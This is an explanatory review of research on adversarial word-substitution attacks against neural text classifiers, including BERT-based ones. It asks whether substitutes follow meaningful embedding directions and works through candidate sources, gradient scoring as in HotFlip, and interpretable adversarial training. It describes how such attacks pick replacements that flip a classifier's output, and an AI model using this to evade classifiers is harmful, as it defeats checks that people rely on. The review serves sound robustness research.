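# Do adversarial word substitutions follow meaningful directions in word embeddings?

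## Word vectors, adversarial substitutions and the claims to be tested

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as positive and negative product reviews, or spam and ordinary e-mail. Neural-network classifiers can do this well and still change their output when somebody replaces one word with another of nearly the same meaning. Researchers call such a swap an adversarial substitution. A neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so subtracting the old word's vector from the new word's vector gives a difference that describes the swap. Since 2013 many researchers have interpreted certain differences between word vectors as relations of meaning, such as "female counterpart of" or "capital of". One could interpret adversarial substitutions in the same way, as steps in some meaningful direction that the classifier handles badly.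 That interpretation usually combines several claims, which need separate tests.

### Word embeddings and how to compare them

A word embedding is a vector that represents a word. A computer can learn it from the contexts in which the word occurs, or while training on a task such as sorting reviews. Learning from contexts relies on the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who reads the word in sentences about garlic and rice, and has seen *spinach* and *chard* in similar sentences, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

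The crudest embedding just counts neighbours. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, *pie* occurs near *cherry* 442 times, *data* 8 times and *computer* twice, so on those three context words the vector for *cherry* is (442, 8, 2). For *digital* it is (5, 1683, 1670) and for *information* (5, 3982, 3325). The usual measure of likeness between two such vectors v and w is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

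cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The dot product v · w multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means that they are perpendicular, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0.996 for *information* and *digital* and 0.018 for *information* and *cherry*. The cosine divides by the lengths because frequent words have larger counts, so the raw dot product would be larger for them whatever their meaning.

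A word's nearest neighbour is the vocabulary word whose vector is closest to its own, usually measured by cosine similarity. We can find it by computing the word's similarity to every other word in the vocabulary and sorting the results. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the closest words to *frog* are, in order, *frogs*, *toad* and *litoria*, a genus of tree frogs.

Most embeddings in use are much shorter than the rows of a table of counts. The skip-gram method, part of the 2013 word2vec software, starts with random vectors and runs through a large body of text, moving each word's vector towards those of nearby words and away from those of words drawn at random. The result typically has between 50 and 1,000 numbers per word, none of which has a clear interpretation by itself. If the space has a direction for formality or gender, it will be a combination of several of these numbers,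 which somebody has to find. Word2vec and GloVe also give each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence, while later language models compute a new one for each context. A classifier may also have learned its own embeddings, so a word's vector always depends on the model it comes from.

### What Mikolov and colleagues claimed in 2013

The offset from one word to another is the vector of the second word minus the vector of the first. In a substitution, the first word is the original and the second is the substitute. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and several co-authors claimed that offsets carry meaning too. Their best-known example is king − man + woman ≈ queen. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a point whose nearest word is *queen*. The offset from *king* to *queen* therefore roughly equals the offset from *man* to *woman*.

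Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) explain this procedure, called the analogy test, with a simpler example in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. To find the word that relates to *small* as *biggest* relates to *big*, they compute biggest − big + small and search the vocabulary for the word with the closest vector by cosine, excluding the three words in the question. With well-trained vectors, the search can return *smallest*. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), from the same group, adds a geographical example in which Madrid − Spain + France is closer to *Paris* than to any other word. Jurafsky and Martin trace the idea behind the test to Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who in 1973 proposed solving analogy puzzles by completing a parallelogram, so that the step from *apple* to *tree*, starting from *grape*, should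 end near *vine*.

*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) states the assumption that connects this arithmetic to meaning. If *Paris* minus *France* points the same way as *Beijing* minus *China*, and as the offsets of other capitals and countries, then one can regard the shared direction as encoding the relation "capital of". A semantic direction is a direction shared by the offsets of many word pairs whose meanings are related in the same way. The analogy test can succeed without such a direction, so it needs controls.

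Direction and nearness also play different roles in the analogy. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, point out that a search from *king* using only the man-to-woman direction and ignoring distance would probably return feminine words unrelated to royalty.

Mikolov and colleagues' test covers fourteen types of relation, including country and currency, adjective and comparative, and singular and plural. It does not cover synonymy, though many word-replacement attacks try to use synonyms. So even a perfect score on the test would not show whether adversarial substitutions behave the same way.

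### What an adversarial substitution is

Here is an invented case. A classifier correctly labels this review as positive:

"I bought this blender in May and I love it."

Somebody changes one word:

"I purchased this blender in May and I love it."

Any human reader would still call the review positive, but the classifier now outputs "negative". The change from *bought* to *purchased* is therefore an adversarial substitution, a replacement that is meant to preserve the correct label but makes the model change its answer. Replacing *love* with *hate* would also flip the output, but that substitution isn't adversarial because the correct label changes too. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such attacks, describes the constraints that attackers commonly impose, such as requiring the new text to keep the original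 meaning or not to look suspicious to a person.

When the attacker replaces *bought* with *purchased*, they add the offset purchased − bought to the embedding of *bought*. This offset is one example of a perturbation, which is any vector added to a word's embedding. Some perturbations lead to a point where no word lies, and these don't correspond to any sentence that someone could type.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

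Suppose a researcher concludes that "the attack moves words along a formality direction". That short sentence contains four claims:

1. Nearness: the substitute lies near the original word.
2. Relation: the two words stand in a relation that one can name.
3. Shared direction: the offsets of many such pairs point the same way.
4. Cause: movement along that direction produces the classifier's error.

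The blender review is enough to distinguish them if we use invented vectors. In a toy two-dimensional space, let *bought* be (20, 10) and *purchased* be (23, 11). Their cosine similarity is above 0.99, and the offset from *bought* to *purchased* is (3, 1).

Nearness is easy to test by computing the cosine between *bought* and *purchased* in a stated embedding and checking where *purchased* ranks among the neighbours of *bought*. The rank matters because a cosine means little without knowing how close other words are. But nearness is weak evidence of anything else, because many attackers draw their candidates from the original word's neighbours, which guarantees nearness before the classifier is run.

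A researcher might show the pair to three people and ask what changes from one word to the other. The first says that *purchased* is more formal, the second that it suggests a larger sum of money, and the third that nothing changes. The cosine has not changed, but the three people do not agree on a relation between the words. Real neighbours in an embedding space are prone to this problem. Roth and colleagues note that they include synonyms, but also antonyms such as *fast* and *slow*, and words such as *English*, *American* and *Australian* that belong to one category and mean different things.

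In 1983, long before word2vec, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a related distinction between similarity of attributes and similarity of relations (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*). A planet and an electron share few attributes, but the planet orbits the sun much as the electron orbits the nucleus in the familiar picture of the atom. Cosine similarity between two words is closer to similarity of attributes. Establishing a relation between them requires judges who choose from a list fixed in advance, without seeing the vectors or the classifier's output, and who mostly agree. Without these checks, researchers can choose the label after the fact, and with a little ingenuity they can find one for almost any pair.

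Suppose the judges do agree that *purchased* is the more formal word, and that *assisted* is more formal than *helped*. Let *helped* be at (10, 20) and *assisted* at (9, 23). The cosine within this pair is again above 0.99, but the offset is (−1, 3), and its dot product with the first pair's offset, (3, 1), is −3 + 3 = 0. The two offsets are perpendicular, so two close pairs can have the same relation without sharing a direction.

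The offset between two word vectors reflects every difference in how the words occur, and the relation the judges named is only one of them. Jurafsky and Martin cite the linguistic principle of contrast, which holds that a difference in form always brings some difference in meaning. For example, *water* and *H2O* suit different kinds of text. The other differences between *bought* and *purchased* need not resemble those between *helped* and *assisted*.

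Establishing a shared direction therefore requires many word pairs in the same relation, and the cosine between every two of their offsets. A clearly positive average cosine is not enough. The true pairs must also be more parallel than random pairings of the same words. If everyday verbs occupied one region of the space and formal verbs another, the offset from *bought* to *assisted* would point roughly the same way as the offset from *helped* to *purchased*, though neither is a pair of synonyms. Fournier and colleagues make this point about countries and capitals.

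Finally, grant the direction. Move *assisted* to (13, 19), so that its offset from *helped* becomes (3, −1). The cosine with (3, 1) is now 0.8, and let dozens of further pairs scatter in the same way around the first axis. By any reasonable standard this toy space has a formality direction. Whether it causes the error is a matter of how the classifier responds, and a first estimate comes from the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the input raises the model's error fastest. Roth and colleagues describe how attackers use it to rank possible replacements:

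change in error ≈ gradient · offset

They prefer the dot product to the cosine here because the length of the step matters as well as its direction. If the gradient at *bought* is (0, 2), the estimated change in error from switching to *purchased* is 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2. All of it comes from the second coordinate, and the long step along the formality axis contributes nothing. If *assisted* replaces *helped* in a sentence with the same gradient, the estimate is −2, so the more formal word is estimated to reduce the error. In this invented example, *purchased* might increase the error because it mostly accompanied complaints and demands for refunds in the classifier's training reviews, or because it is rarer than *bought*.

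The gradient gives only an estimate, which relies on the error changing almost linearly around the starting point and the rest of the input staying fixed. Roth and colleagues doubt that either condition holds in most cases. A causal claim requires interventions on the classifier itself. One test would be to move many other words the same distance along the proposed direction, count the errors, and compare that count with the result of moving the same words equally far in other directions. Another would be to take successful substitutions, remove the part of the offset that lies along the proposed direction, and see whether the error goes away. Both tests must use the classifier's own embedding space, because a formality direction in GloVe is not by itself evidence about a model with different vectors.

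### Why the answer matters

If all four claims held for formality, many separate failures would have the same explanation, which is that the classifier's output shifts towards "negative" as the wording becomes more formal. That would explain the blender review and also make a prediction that can be tested. Replacing *began* with *commenced* should push a positive review towards "negative", even if no attacker has tried that pair. If it does not, that would be evidence against the explanation. Nearness alone makes no such prediction, because it gives no reason why one close word should cause an error and another should not.

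A causal direction would also suggest a repair. Developers could add formal but happy reviews to the training data, or they could remove the formality component from the vectors. Researchers have similarly transformed embeddings to remove gender stereotypes, though according to Jurafsky and Martin, such methods may reduce the bias but do not eliminate it. A repair is less likely to work if the direction merely accompanies the error. In the last version of the toy space, deleting the formality axis would leave the estimated increase in error at exactly 2, and the blender review would still be classified as negative.

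## Collecting original words and their adversarial substitutes

To test these claims, a researcher needs a collection of adversarial substitutions, usually obtained by running an existing attack on a few thousand texts and saving the replacements. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the routine that most of these attacks follow. The attacker lists the words that may replace each word, called its candidate set, and decides which positions in the text to try first. The attacker then swaps in candidates one position at a time, discarding any swap that fails checks on meaning or grammar, until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

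The successful substitutions can include only relations that are present in the candidate set, however badly the classifier would have handled others. A relation that makes up most of the candidate set will probably appear often among them, even if the classifier handles it no worse than any other.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source of substitutes is the list of a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding such as GloVe. These neighbours are not always synonyms. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on defending classifiers against word substitutions, gives the example of *east*, *west*, *north* and *south*. Many attackers therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016 by adjusting existing word vectors so that synonyms lie closer together and antonyms further apart. TextFooler, a widely used attack from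 2019, takes its candidates from counter-fitted GloVe vectors.

Counter-fitting keeps out most antonyms, but it complicates a test of direction because it uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to move the vectors whose differences are being tested. A pattern in those differences could then come from how people use the words or from the adjustment. A careful tester would also measure the same pairs in the unadjusted vectors and, for any claim about cause, in the classifier's own embeddings.

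WordNet is a database in which lexicographers grouped words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Attackers who use it often pool the sets for all senses. Chiang and Lee use the review "I highly recommend it" to show why this is a problem. Here *recommend* means to express a good opinion, and its only WordNet synonym in that sense is *commend*. But *recommend* can also mean to push for something, so the pooled list includes *urge* and *advocate*, which don't fit the review.

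WordNet also records which words are broader or narrower terms for others. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) leaves these out of its candidate sets because they can lead to unnatural replacements, such as *rank* for *fifth*. That makes sense for an attack, but a collection built from these candidates contains almost no evidence about the step from specific words to general ones.

HowNet is a database of more than a hundred thousand English and Chinese words, annotated with about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) allows one word to replace another if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. Zang and colleagues expect such words to mean the same thing, but that depends on how finely the annotators distinguished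 meanings, and the rule applies whichever sense the sentence uses. They prefer HowNet partly because WordNet has no synonyms for many words, including proper nouns. Substitutions collected with HowNet can therefore include pairs of names, which those collected with WordNet will mostly lack.

The remaining source is a masked language model, a program trained to predict missing words from their context. The best known is BERT, from 2018. An attacker can hide the original word or leave it visible, then take the model's top predictions for that position. Hiding the word produces candidates that fit the sentence but may not have the same meaning as the original, since both *hot* and *cold* fit in "The soup was ___".

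Wang and colleagues use BERT differently, collecting up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word, computing a vector for the word in each sentence, and looking for neighbours among those vectors. The vectors depend on context, so *experienced* has neighbours such as *encountered* and *saw* as a verb, and *skilled* and *trained* as an adjective, whereas an ordinary embedding would mix the two groups.

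### How little the sources overlap

Formento and colleagues measured how much these sources agree. For each word, they took the lists of substitutes from two sources and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Between counter-fitted vectors and WordNet, the index averaged 1.6% over all words, and the highest for any single word was 23.4%.

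The other averages are also low. Counter-fitted vectors and BERT overlap by 3.6%, and WordNet and BERT by 2%. The highest average, 10.4%, is between counter-fitted vectors and the ordinary GloVe vectors, although the former are an adjusted version of the latter. (For one word, those two lists overlap by 73%.)

The Jaccard index exaggerates the disagreement when one list is much longer than the other. If WordNet had five synonyms for a word and an embedding had fifty neighbours that included all five, the index would be only 10%. The sources' vocabularies also differ, and only 47.5% of the words in the counter-fitted embeddings are in WordNet. Even so, two researchers could attack the same classifier with the same texts, take their candidates from different sources, and end up with almost entirely different pairs. If one of them found a shared direction, that would be weak evidence about the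 other's pairs, which would need to be measured too.

One result in the same paper suggests that the different substitutions still have something in common. Formento and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier of film reviews to compute similar internal features for original and altered texts. With ordinary training, the classifier's accuracy under attack by TextFooler was 13.8%. Training it this way on substitutions from WordNet raised its accuracy to 38.2%, almost as high as the 39.0% from training on TextFooler's own substitutions. But this result concerns features of whole texts in a late layer of the model, and it doesn't show that the word offsets are parallel. The common factor could simply be that the altered texts contain odder wording.

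### What the candidate lists contain

Chiang and Lee sorted substitute words by their relation to the originals. They began with PWWS, a 2019 attack that uses WordNet, and examined the texts with which it had fooled a BERT classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. In 4,140 altered texts, it had replaced 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the sense used in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense of the word, like *urge* for *recommend* in the review. A further 3.8% were morphological variants, such as a different tense of the same verb or a noun formed from it. A program decided which sense each text used, so its mistakes would shift words between the first two groups. Even so, the program would have to be wrong very often for most of the replacements to be true synonyms in context.

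They then drew 30 candidates from three other sources for each word that TextFooler had replaced in the same news collection. The table gives the average number of candidates of each kind.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, matching sense | Synonym, other sense | Morphological variant | Antonym | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted GloVe neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
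| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

More than 90% of the candidates from every source fall under "other". Chiang and Lee think most of these are unrelated words that no attacker should use, and they give examples but did not ask human judges. The label means only that WordNet does not list the two words as synonyms, antonyms or variants of each other. It would therefore also cover a broader term, another member of the same category, or a formal equivalent that the lexicographers missed. Most of the uncertainty about semantic directions lies in this group, which may be mostly noise or may contain relations that nobody has labelled.

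The table describes candidates before any filtering, so it does not give the proportions among successful substitutions. It does show that researchers need to check such pairs before calling them "synonyms".

### Choosing a candidate by its gradient

An attacker can choose among the candidates by running the classifier on each one, but this takes many runs. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, introduced a faster method for attackers who have access to the inside of the model. They designed it for changing single letters and then adapted it to whole words. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use the same method against translation programs and write it in terms of word embeddings. Every possible replacement gets a score, which is the estimated change in error from the previous section:

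score(i, ŵ) = (ŵ − wᵢ) · gᵢ

Here i is a position in the text, wᵢ is the embedding of the word now at that position, and ŵ is the embedding of a candidate, so ŵ − wᵢ is the offset. The gradient of the model's error with respect to wᵢ is gᵢ. Each entry of gᵢ is the rate at which the error grows as the corresponding number in wᵢ increases. The dot is the inner product (also called the dot product). The attacker computes the score for every position and every allowed word and makes the replacement with the highest score. The model runs only once forwards, to compute the error, and once backwards, to compute all the gradients.

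Ebrahimi and colleagues write the rule using one-hot vectors instead. A word's one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for that word and 0 everywhere else. Replacing word a with word b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in error is the derivative of the error with respect to b's entry minus the derivative with respect to a's. The two versions agree because the model obtains an embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by a table of embeddings. By the chain rule, the derivative for each word's entry is therefore the inner product of that word's embedding with gᵢ. Subtracting a's derivative from b's gives the inner product of the offset with gᵢ.

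In the toy space from the previous section, the word *bought* is at (20, 10) and its gradient is (0, 2). Suppose the candidates are *purchased* at (23, 11), *acquired* at (21, 14) and *banana* at (5, 40). Their offsets from *bought* are (3, 1), (1, 4) and (−15, 30), so their scores are 2, 8 and 60. The rule selects *banana*, and without further constraints the attacker would write "I banana this blender in May". The inner product grows with the length of the offset, so a distant word can easily score higher than a close one.

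Michel and colleagues found replacements of this sort in practice. In the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained rule replaced *pourquoi* with *construisant* ("building"). They therefore restricted the search to the original word's 10 nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space, because close words are more likely to be related in meaning and because the score, a linear estimate, is more reliable for a short step. The constraint helped only a little. In the same question, the rule now chose *interrogez* ("interrogate"). For one French-to-English model, with three words replaced per sentence, the constraint raised the average similarity between original and altered sentences from 74.3 to 77.6 out of 100 on a measure of shared character sequences. For comparison, 90% of the French sentence pairs that human raters judged essentially equal in meaning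 scored above 78.

Ebrahimi and colleagues set stricter conditions for their word-level attack on a classifier of film reviews. The original word and its substitute had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech. They also ruled out replacing very common function words or swapping a word for another form of itself. In the toy space, the first condition excludes *banana*, whose cosine with *bought* is about 0.55, so the attack chooses *acquired*. Under these conditions, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replaced words, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

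They print five of the 41. In two of them, a positive word in a very negative review is replaced by a stronger one: *good* becomes *terrific* and *nice* becomes *wonderful*. These two could share a direction of intensity, but the other three (*intriguing* to *interesting*, *pleasing* to *satisfying* and *exudes* to *infuses*) don't fit it, and five published illustrations are not a representative sample. Any pairs found by this method also have a problem, because the rule favors offsets that point along the gradient. Offsets chosen at similar gradients may resemble one another for that reason alone.

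### Similarity thresholds and human judgements

Requiring a minimum cosine similarity changes the mix of relations between original words and their substitutes. Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity in the counter-fitted space separates synonyms in the matching sense from other kinds of words. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect filter scores 1 and, by their account, guessing scores 0.5. Cosine similarity separated these synonyms very well from antonyms (0.98) and random words (0.90 to 0.92), but poorly from synonyms in another sense (0.63). For morphological variants it scored 0.43, worse than guessing, because a word's variants tend to lie closer to it than its synonyms do. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove true synonyms before plurals and past tenses.

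Human judges find many substitutions unacceptable at the usual thresholds. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed crowd workers original and altered texts side by side and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Ten workers rated each pair from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the researchers set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack that also uses counter-fitted neighbours averaged 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer. In one film review, TextFooler replaced *riveting* with *baffling* and *ride* with *motorbike*. Like *love* and *hate* in the blender review, *riveting* and *baffling* arguably call for different labels, so the pair doesn't belong in the collection.

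Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose new thresholds. They raised the minimum cosine between a word and its substitute from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between vectors for the whole texts, and added an automatic grammar checker. The average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three collections that people judged. Across five collections, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word-level threshold caused much of this drop, since removing only that threshold brought the success rate back to 53–87%.

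Chiang and Lee found that many of the substitutions that survived the stricter attack's settings were ungrammatical changes of verb form. The grammar checker missed most errors of this kind. In a separate test, they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each sentence, and the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. Morris and colleagues' first-page example also changes an inflection, from "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". If the offsets in such a collection shared a direction, it might be the one from singular to plural, which has long been part of Mikolov and colleagues' analogy test and has nothing to do with synonyms.

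Loose settings remained in use after these criticisms. In 2024, Formento and colleagues followed earlier work in allowing 50 candidates per word and a text similarity of about 0.84. In one altered news story they print, the attack replaced "the majors", the golf tournaments Tiger Woods had lost out on, with "the commandant", a term for a military officer.

### What to record for each pair

Most attacks replace several words in the same text. TextFooler changes about 9 words out of 39 in an average news story, and only the combination is known to produce the error, so some of the replacements may not be adversarial on their own. To find the ones that are, the tester can keep only texts in which one replacement was enough, or put each substitute into the original text by itself and run the classifier again.

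For every pair that remains, other researchers will need to know the following:

- The attack, including the classifier, the texts, and the rule for choosing positions and words. Small variations matter here. Michel and colleagues, for example, got better results when they kept only the sign of each entry in the gradient, which changes the direction that the search favours.
- The candidate source, with the number of candidates per word and any filter on part of speech, word sense or inflection.
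- The similarity thresholds for words and for whole texts, and the models that computed the similarities.
- The embedding space in which the attacker found the candidates, and the one in which the tester measures the offsets, if they differ.
- The full sentence, so that judges can decide which sense of the word it uses and whether the correct label has changed.
- All the candidates for that position, including those that failed.

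Testing whether substitutions follow a meaningful direction requires the failed candidates, which are easy to discard because researchers rarely need them to report an attack's success rate. Suppose 70 out of 100 successful substitutes are more formal than the words they replaced. If 70% of the failed candidates are also more formal, the candidate source explains the pattern, and formality has no visible connection with the classifier's errors. If only 40% are, the difference is worth investigating.

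The record should include the reason each rejected or untried candidate wasn't chosen. Some candidates break a constraint, so the attacker discards them even if they would have changed the classifier's prediction. Others pass the constraints but don't change the prediction. Many more are never run through the classifier, because the search stopped at the first success or because their gradient score was too low. The tester can run the classifier on these untried candidates afterwards. This takes at most 50 runs for a position with 50 candidates, and it gives a comparison group that doesn't depend on the attacker's search order.

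## Naming a perturbation by its nearest words

Every substitution in such a collection ends at a real word. An attacker can also skip the candidate set and move a word's embedding a little way along the gradient, usually to a point where no word lies. To interpret the move, a researcher looks for the word it most resembles. If moves away from *better* kept resembling *worse*, that could suggest that the classifier is sensitive to a direction of meaning, but the soundness of that inference would depend a good deal on how the researcher picked the word.

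### Two naming rules

Let w be the embedding of the original word and r the perturbation. The end-point rule takes the nearest neighbour of the point w + r. The direction rule ignores where the move ends and takes the word k whose offset from the original has the highest cosine similarity with the perturbation:

cos(r, wₖ − w)

The two rules can disagree even in the toy space, where *bought* is at (20, 10), *purchased* at (23, 11), *acquired* at (21, 14) and *banana* at (5, 40). The gradient at *bought* is (0, 2), so a perturbation of length 1 along it is (0, 1), which ends at (20, 11). The closest word is *bought* itself, at a distance of 1. If we exclude the original word, the closest is *purchased* at 3.00, followed by *acquired* at 3.16. The direction rule instead picks *acquired*, which has a cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for *banana* and 0.32 for *purchased*.

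A longer perturbation of (0, 4) ends at (20, 14), one unit from *acquired*, and both rules return that word. With short steps, the end-point rule tends to return the original word, which is uninformative. The direction rule always returns some other word, however far away it is. If *acquired* were missing from this vocabulary, the direction rule would return *banana* for the short perturbation, though the step covers only 3% of the distance to it.

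### Free perturbations and the neighbours of "good"

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, were the first to train text classifiers on perturbed word embeddings. For each training text they computed the perturbation

r = ε × g / |g|

where g is the gradient of the error with respect to all the embeddings in the text, joined into one long vector, and ε is a length chosen in advance. They then trained the classifier to give the right answer on the perturbed text as well as on the original. On film reviews from the website IMDB, this lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random noise in place of the gradient only lowered it to 7.20%, because in a space with many dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and so hardly changes the error.

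Miyato and colleagues wrote that a perturbed embedding "does not map to any word", and they did not try to name their perturbations. They presented the method as a way to make classifiers generalise better and did not claim that it would stop real attackers.

The end-point rule has little to offer here because the perturbations are small compared with the distances between words. Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings so that each of the 256 numbers has a variance of 1, which stops the model from making the perturbations negligible by growing its embeddings. A typical embedding then has a length of about 16, the square root of 256. They found that an ε of 5 worked well. Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, that is about 0.3 per word. In the ordinary model, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between *good* and *bad* is 0.361, which means a gap of roughly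 14 for two vectors of length 16. A perturbation of 0.3 covers about 2% of that gap. Even if the full perturbation of 5 fell on one word, it would cover less than half.

Miyato and colleagues list the ten nearest neighbours of *good* and of *bad* after each kind of training. In the ordinary model, the list for *good* begins with *great*, *decent* and *bad*. They attribute the closeness of *good* and *bad* to the model's earlier training as a language model, since the two words can describe the same nouns and so occur in similar contexts. After adversarial training, *bad* dropped from 3rd to 19th among the neighbours of *good*, and the cosine distance between them rose to 0.463. With a variant of the method that needs no labels, *bad* dropped to 21st, at a distance of 0.464. With random noise, it fell only to 6th. Among the neighbours of *bad*, *good* fell from 4th to 36th after adversarial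 training.

These lists give the neighbours of words, so we can't tell from them which way any perturbation pointed. They do show that a word's neighbours depend on how the classifier was trained. The same vector added to *good* could be named *bad* from a list of ten neighbours before adversarial training but not after.

### Restricting the perturbation to nearby words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, wanted perturbations that people could read. Their solution was to build each one out of directions that lead to real words. For a word with embedding w, they found its ten nearest neighbours and turned each offset into a vector of length 1:

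dₖ = (wₖ − w) / |wₖ − w|

The perturbation is a weighted sum of these ten unit vectors:

r(α) = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₁₀d₁₀

They then chose the weights by the same gradient formula as before, except that the gradient is now taken with respect to the weights:

α = ε × g_α / |g_α|

If all the weights start at zero, the chain rule gives the rate at which the error grows with αₖ as the inner product dₖ · g, where g is the ordinary gradient at that word. A neighbour therefore gets a large weight if its direction is close to the gradient's. Sato and colleagues named the perturbation after the neighbour with the largest weight. When the weights start at zero, this is the word the direction rule would give for a free perturbation if only the ten neighbours were eligible.

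Suppose that in the toy space *purchased* and *acquired* are the only neighbours of *bought*, the text consists of that one word, and ε is 1. The inner products with the gradient are 0.63 and 1.94, which gives weights of 0.31 and 0.95 and a perturbation of (0.52, 1.02). Named by its largest weight, the perturbation is *acquired*, but its end point, (20.52, 11.02), is still closest to *bought* and then to *purchased*, so the two rules can disagree even with the restriction. The perturbation's length is about 1.15, which is more than ε, because the two unit vectors point partly in the same direction. The ε of 15 that Sato and colleagues used for their method and the ε of 5 they used for free perturbations therefore did not measure quite the same thing.

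In a positive film review, the restricted method moved *better* towards *worse*. The second task was to find grammatical mistakes in sentences by learners of English. One learner had written *practise* instead of *play*, and the restricted method moved *practise* towards *play*. The free perturbation of *practise* was named *UNFORTUNETELY*.

Sato and colleagues named free perturbations by searching the entire vocabulary for the word with the highest cosine, but named restricted ones from a list of ten close words. Some of the difference between *play* and *UNFORTUNETELY* may therefore come from the number of candidate words. They could have checked this by naming the free perturbations from the same ten words.

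Both of the readable examples also change the correct label, so neither is an adversarial substitution. Replacing *better* with *worse* may well turn a positive review into a negative one, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge, and replacing *practise* with *play* corrects the mistake the classifier was supposed to find.

Sato and colleagues also put some of the named words into the texts. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" in a negative review made the classifier label the review positive, and this pair does look adversarial. They present such cases as typical but give no success rate, so we can't tell how often the named word causes the same error as the perturbation.

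### Keeping a single neighbour

A restricted perturbation is still a mixture of up to ten directions, and the weights can be negative. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, pointed out that Sato and colleagues' method may therefore push a word away from some of its neighbours. Their own method makes the mixture impossible. It first computes a free perturbation r for each word. Among the unit vectors towards the word's 15 nearest neighbours, it finds the one with the highest cosine similarity to r, written u*, and keeps only the part of r that lies along it:

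r̂ = (r · u*) u*

It then sets most of the perturbations in the text to zero, keeping only the largest quarter in the version that worked best. In the toy space, the free perturbation (0, 1) becomes (0.24, 0.94), which points exactly at *acquired*.

Barham and Feizi reran all three methods on the IMDB reviews and kept the best of at least five runs for each. The error rate was 7.31% without adversarial training, 6.42% with free perturbations, 6.42% with Sato and colleagues' restriction and 6.46% with Barham and Feizi's own. They also used a language model to measure perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. Perplexity was 117.93 for the original reviews, 119.02 with Barham and Feizi's restriction, 122.53 with free perturbations and 123.86 with Sato and colleagues' restriction. Sato and colleagues' restriction was meant to make perturbations readable, but it produced sequences less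 like normal text than the free perturbations did. Barham and Feizi suspect this is because the step size was much larger and because nothing limited how many neighbour directions the perturbation of a word could mix.

Their figures show two names for each perturbed word, one from each rule. For all three methods, the perturbed vectors tend to lie closer to the original word than to any other. If a classifier's output changes even though the end-point rule still gives every word its original name, those names don't show what caused the change.

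### What readable names are worth

One objection to both methods is that they guarantee a readable word. They allow only directions towards close neighbours, so they will name a close neighbour whatever the gradient is. The names are therefore not evidence about perturbations that can point in any direction.

Sato and colleagues found that the restriction did not reduce performance on most tasks. They had expected it to, because it removes most of a perturbation's freedom. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

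| Task | No adversarial training | Free perturbations | Restricted perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 |
| Elec product reviews | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 |
| RCV1 news topics | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 |
| DBpedia encyclopedia topics | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The two methods practically tied on the grammar task. On DBpedia the restricted method did worse than no adversarial training, but only by about 35 texts out of 70,000. Its advantage on IMDB was 10 reviews out of 25,000, and this disappeared in Barham and Feizi's rerun. The restricted method won by a clearer margin on the other three tasks. Sato and colleagues conclude that the directions towards real words contain useful information for training.

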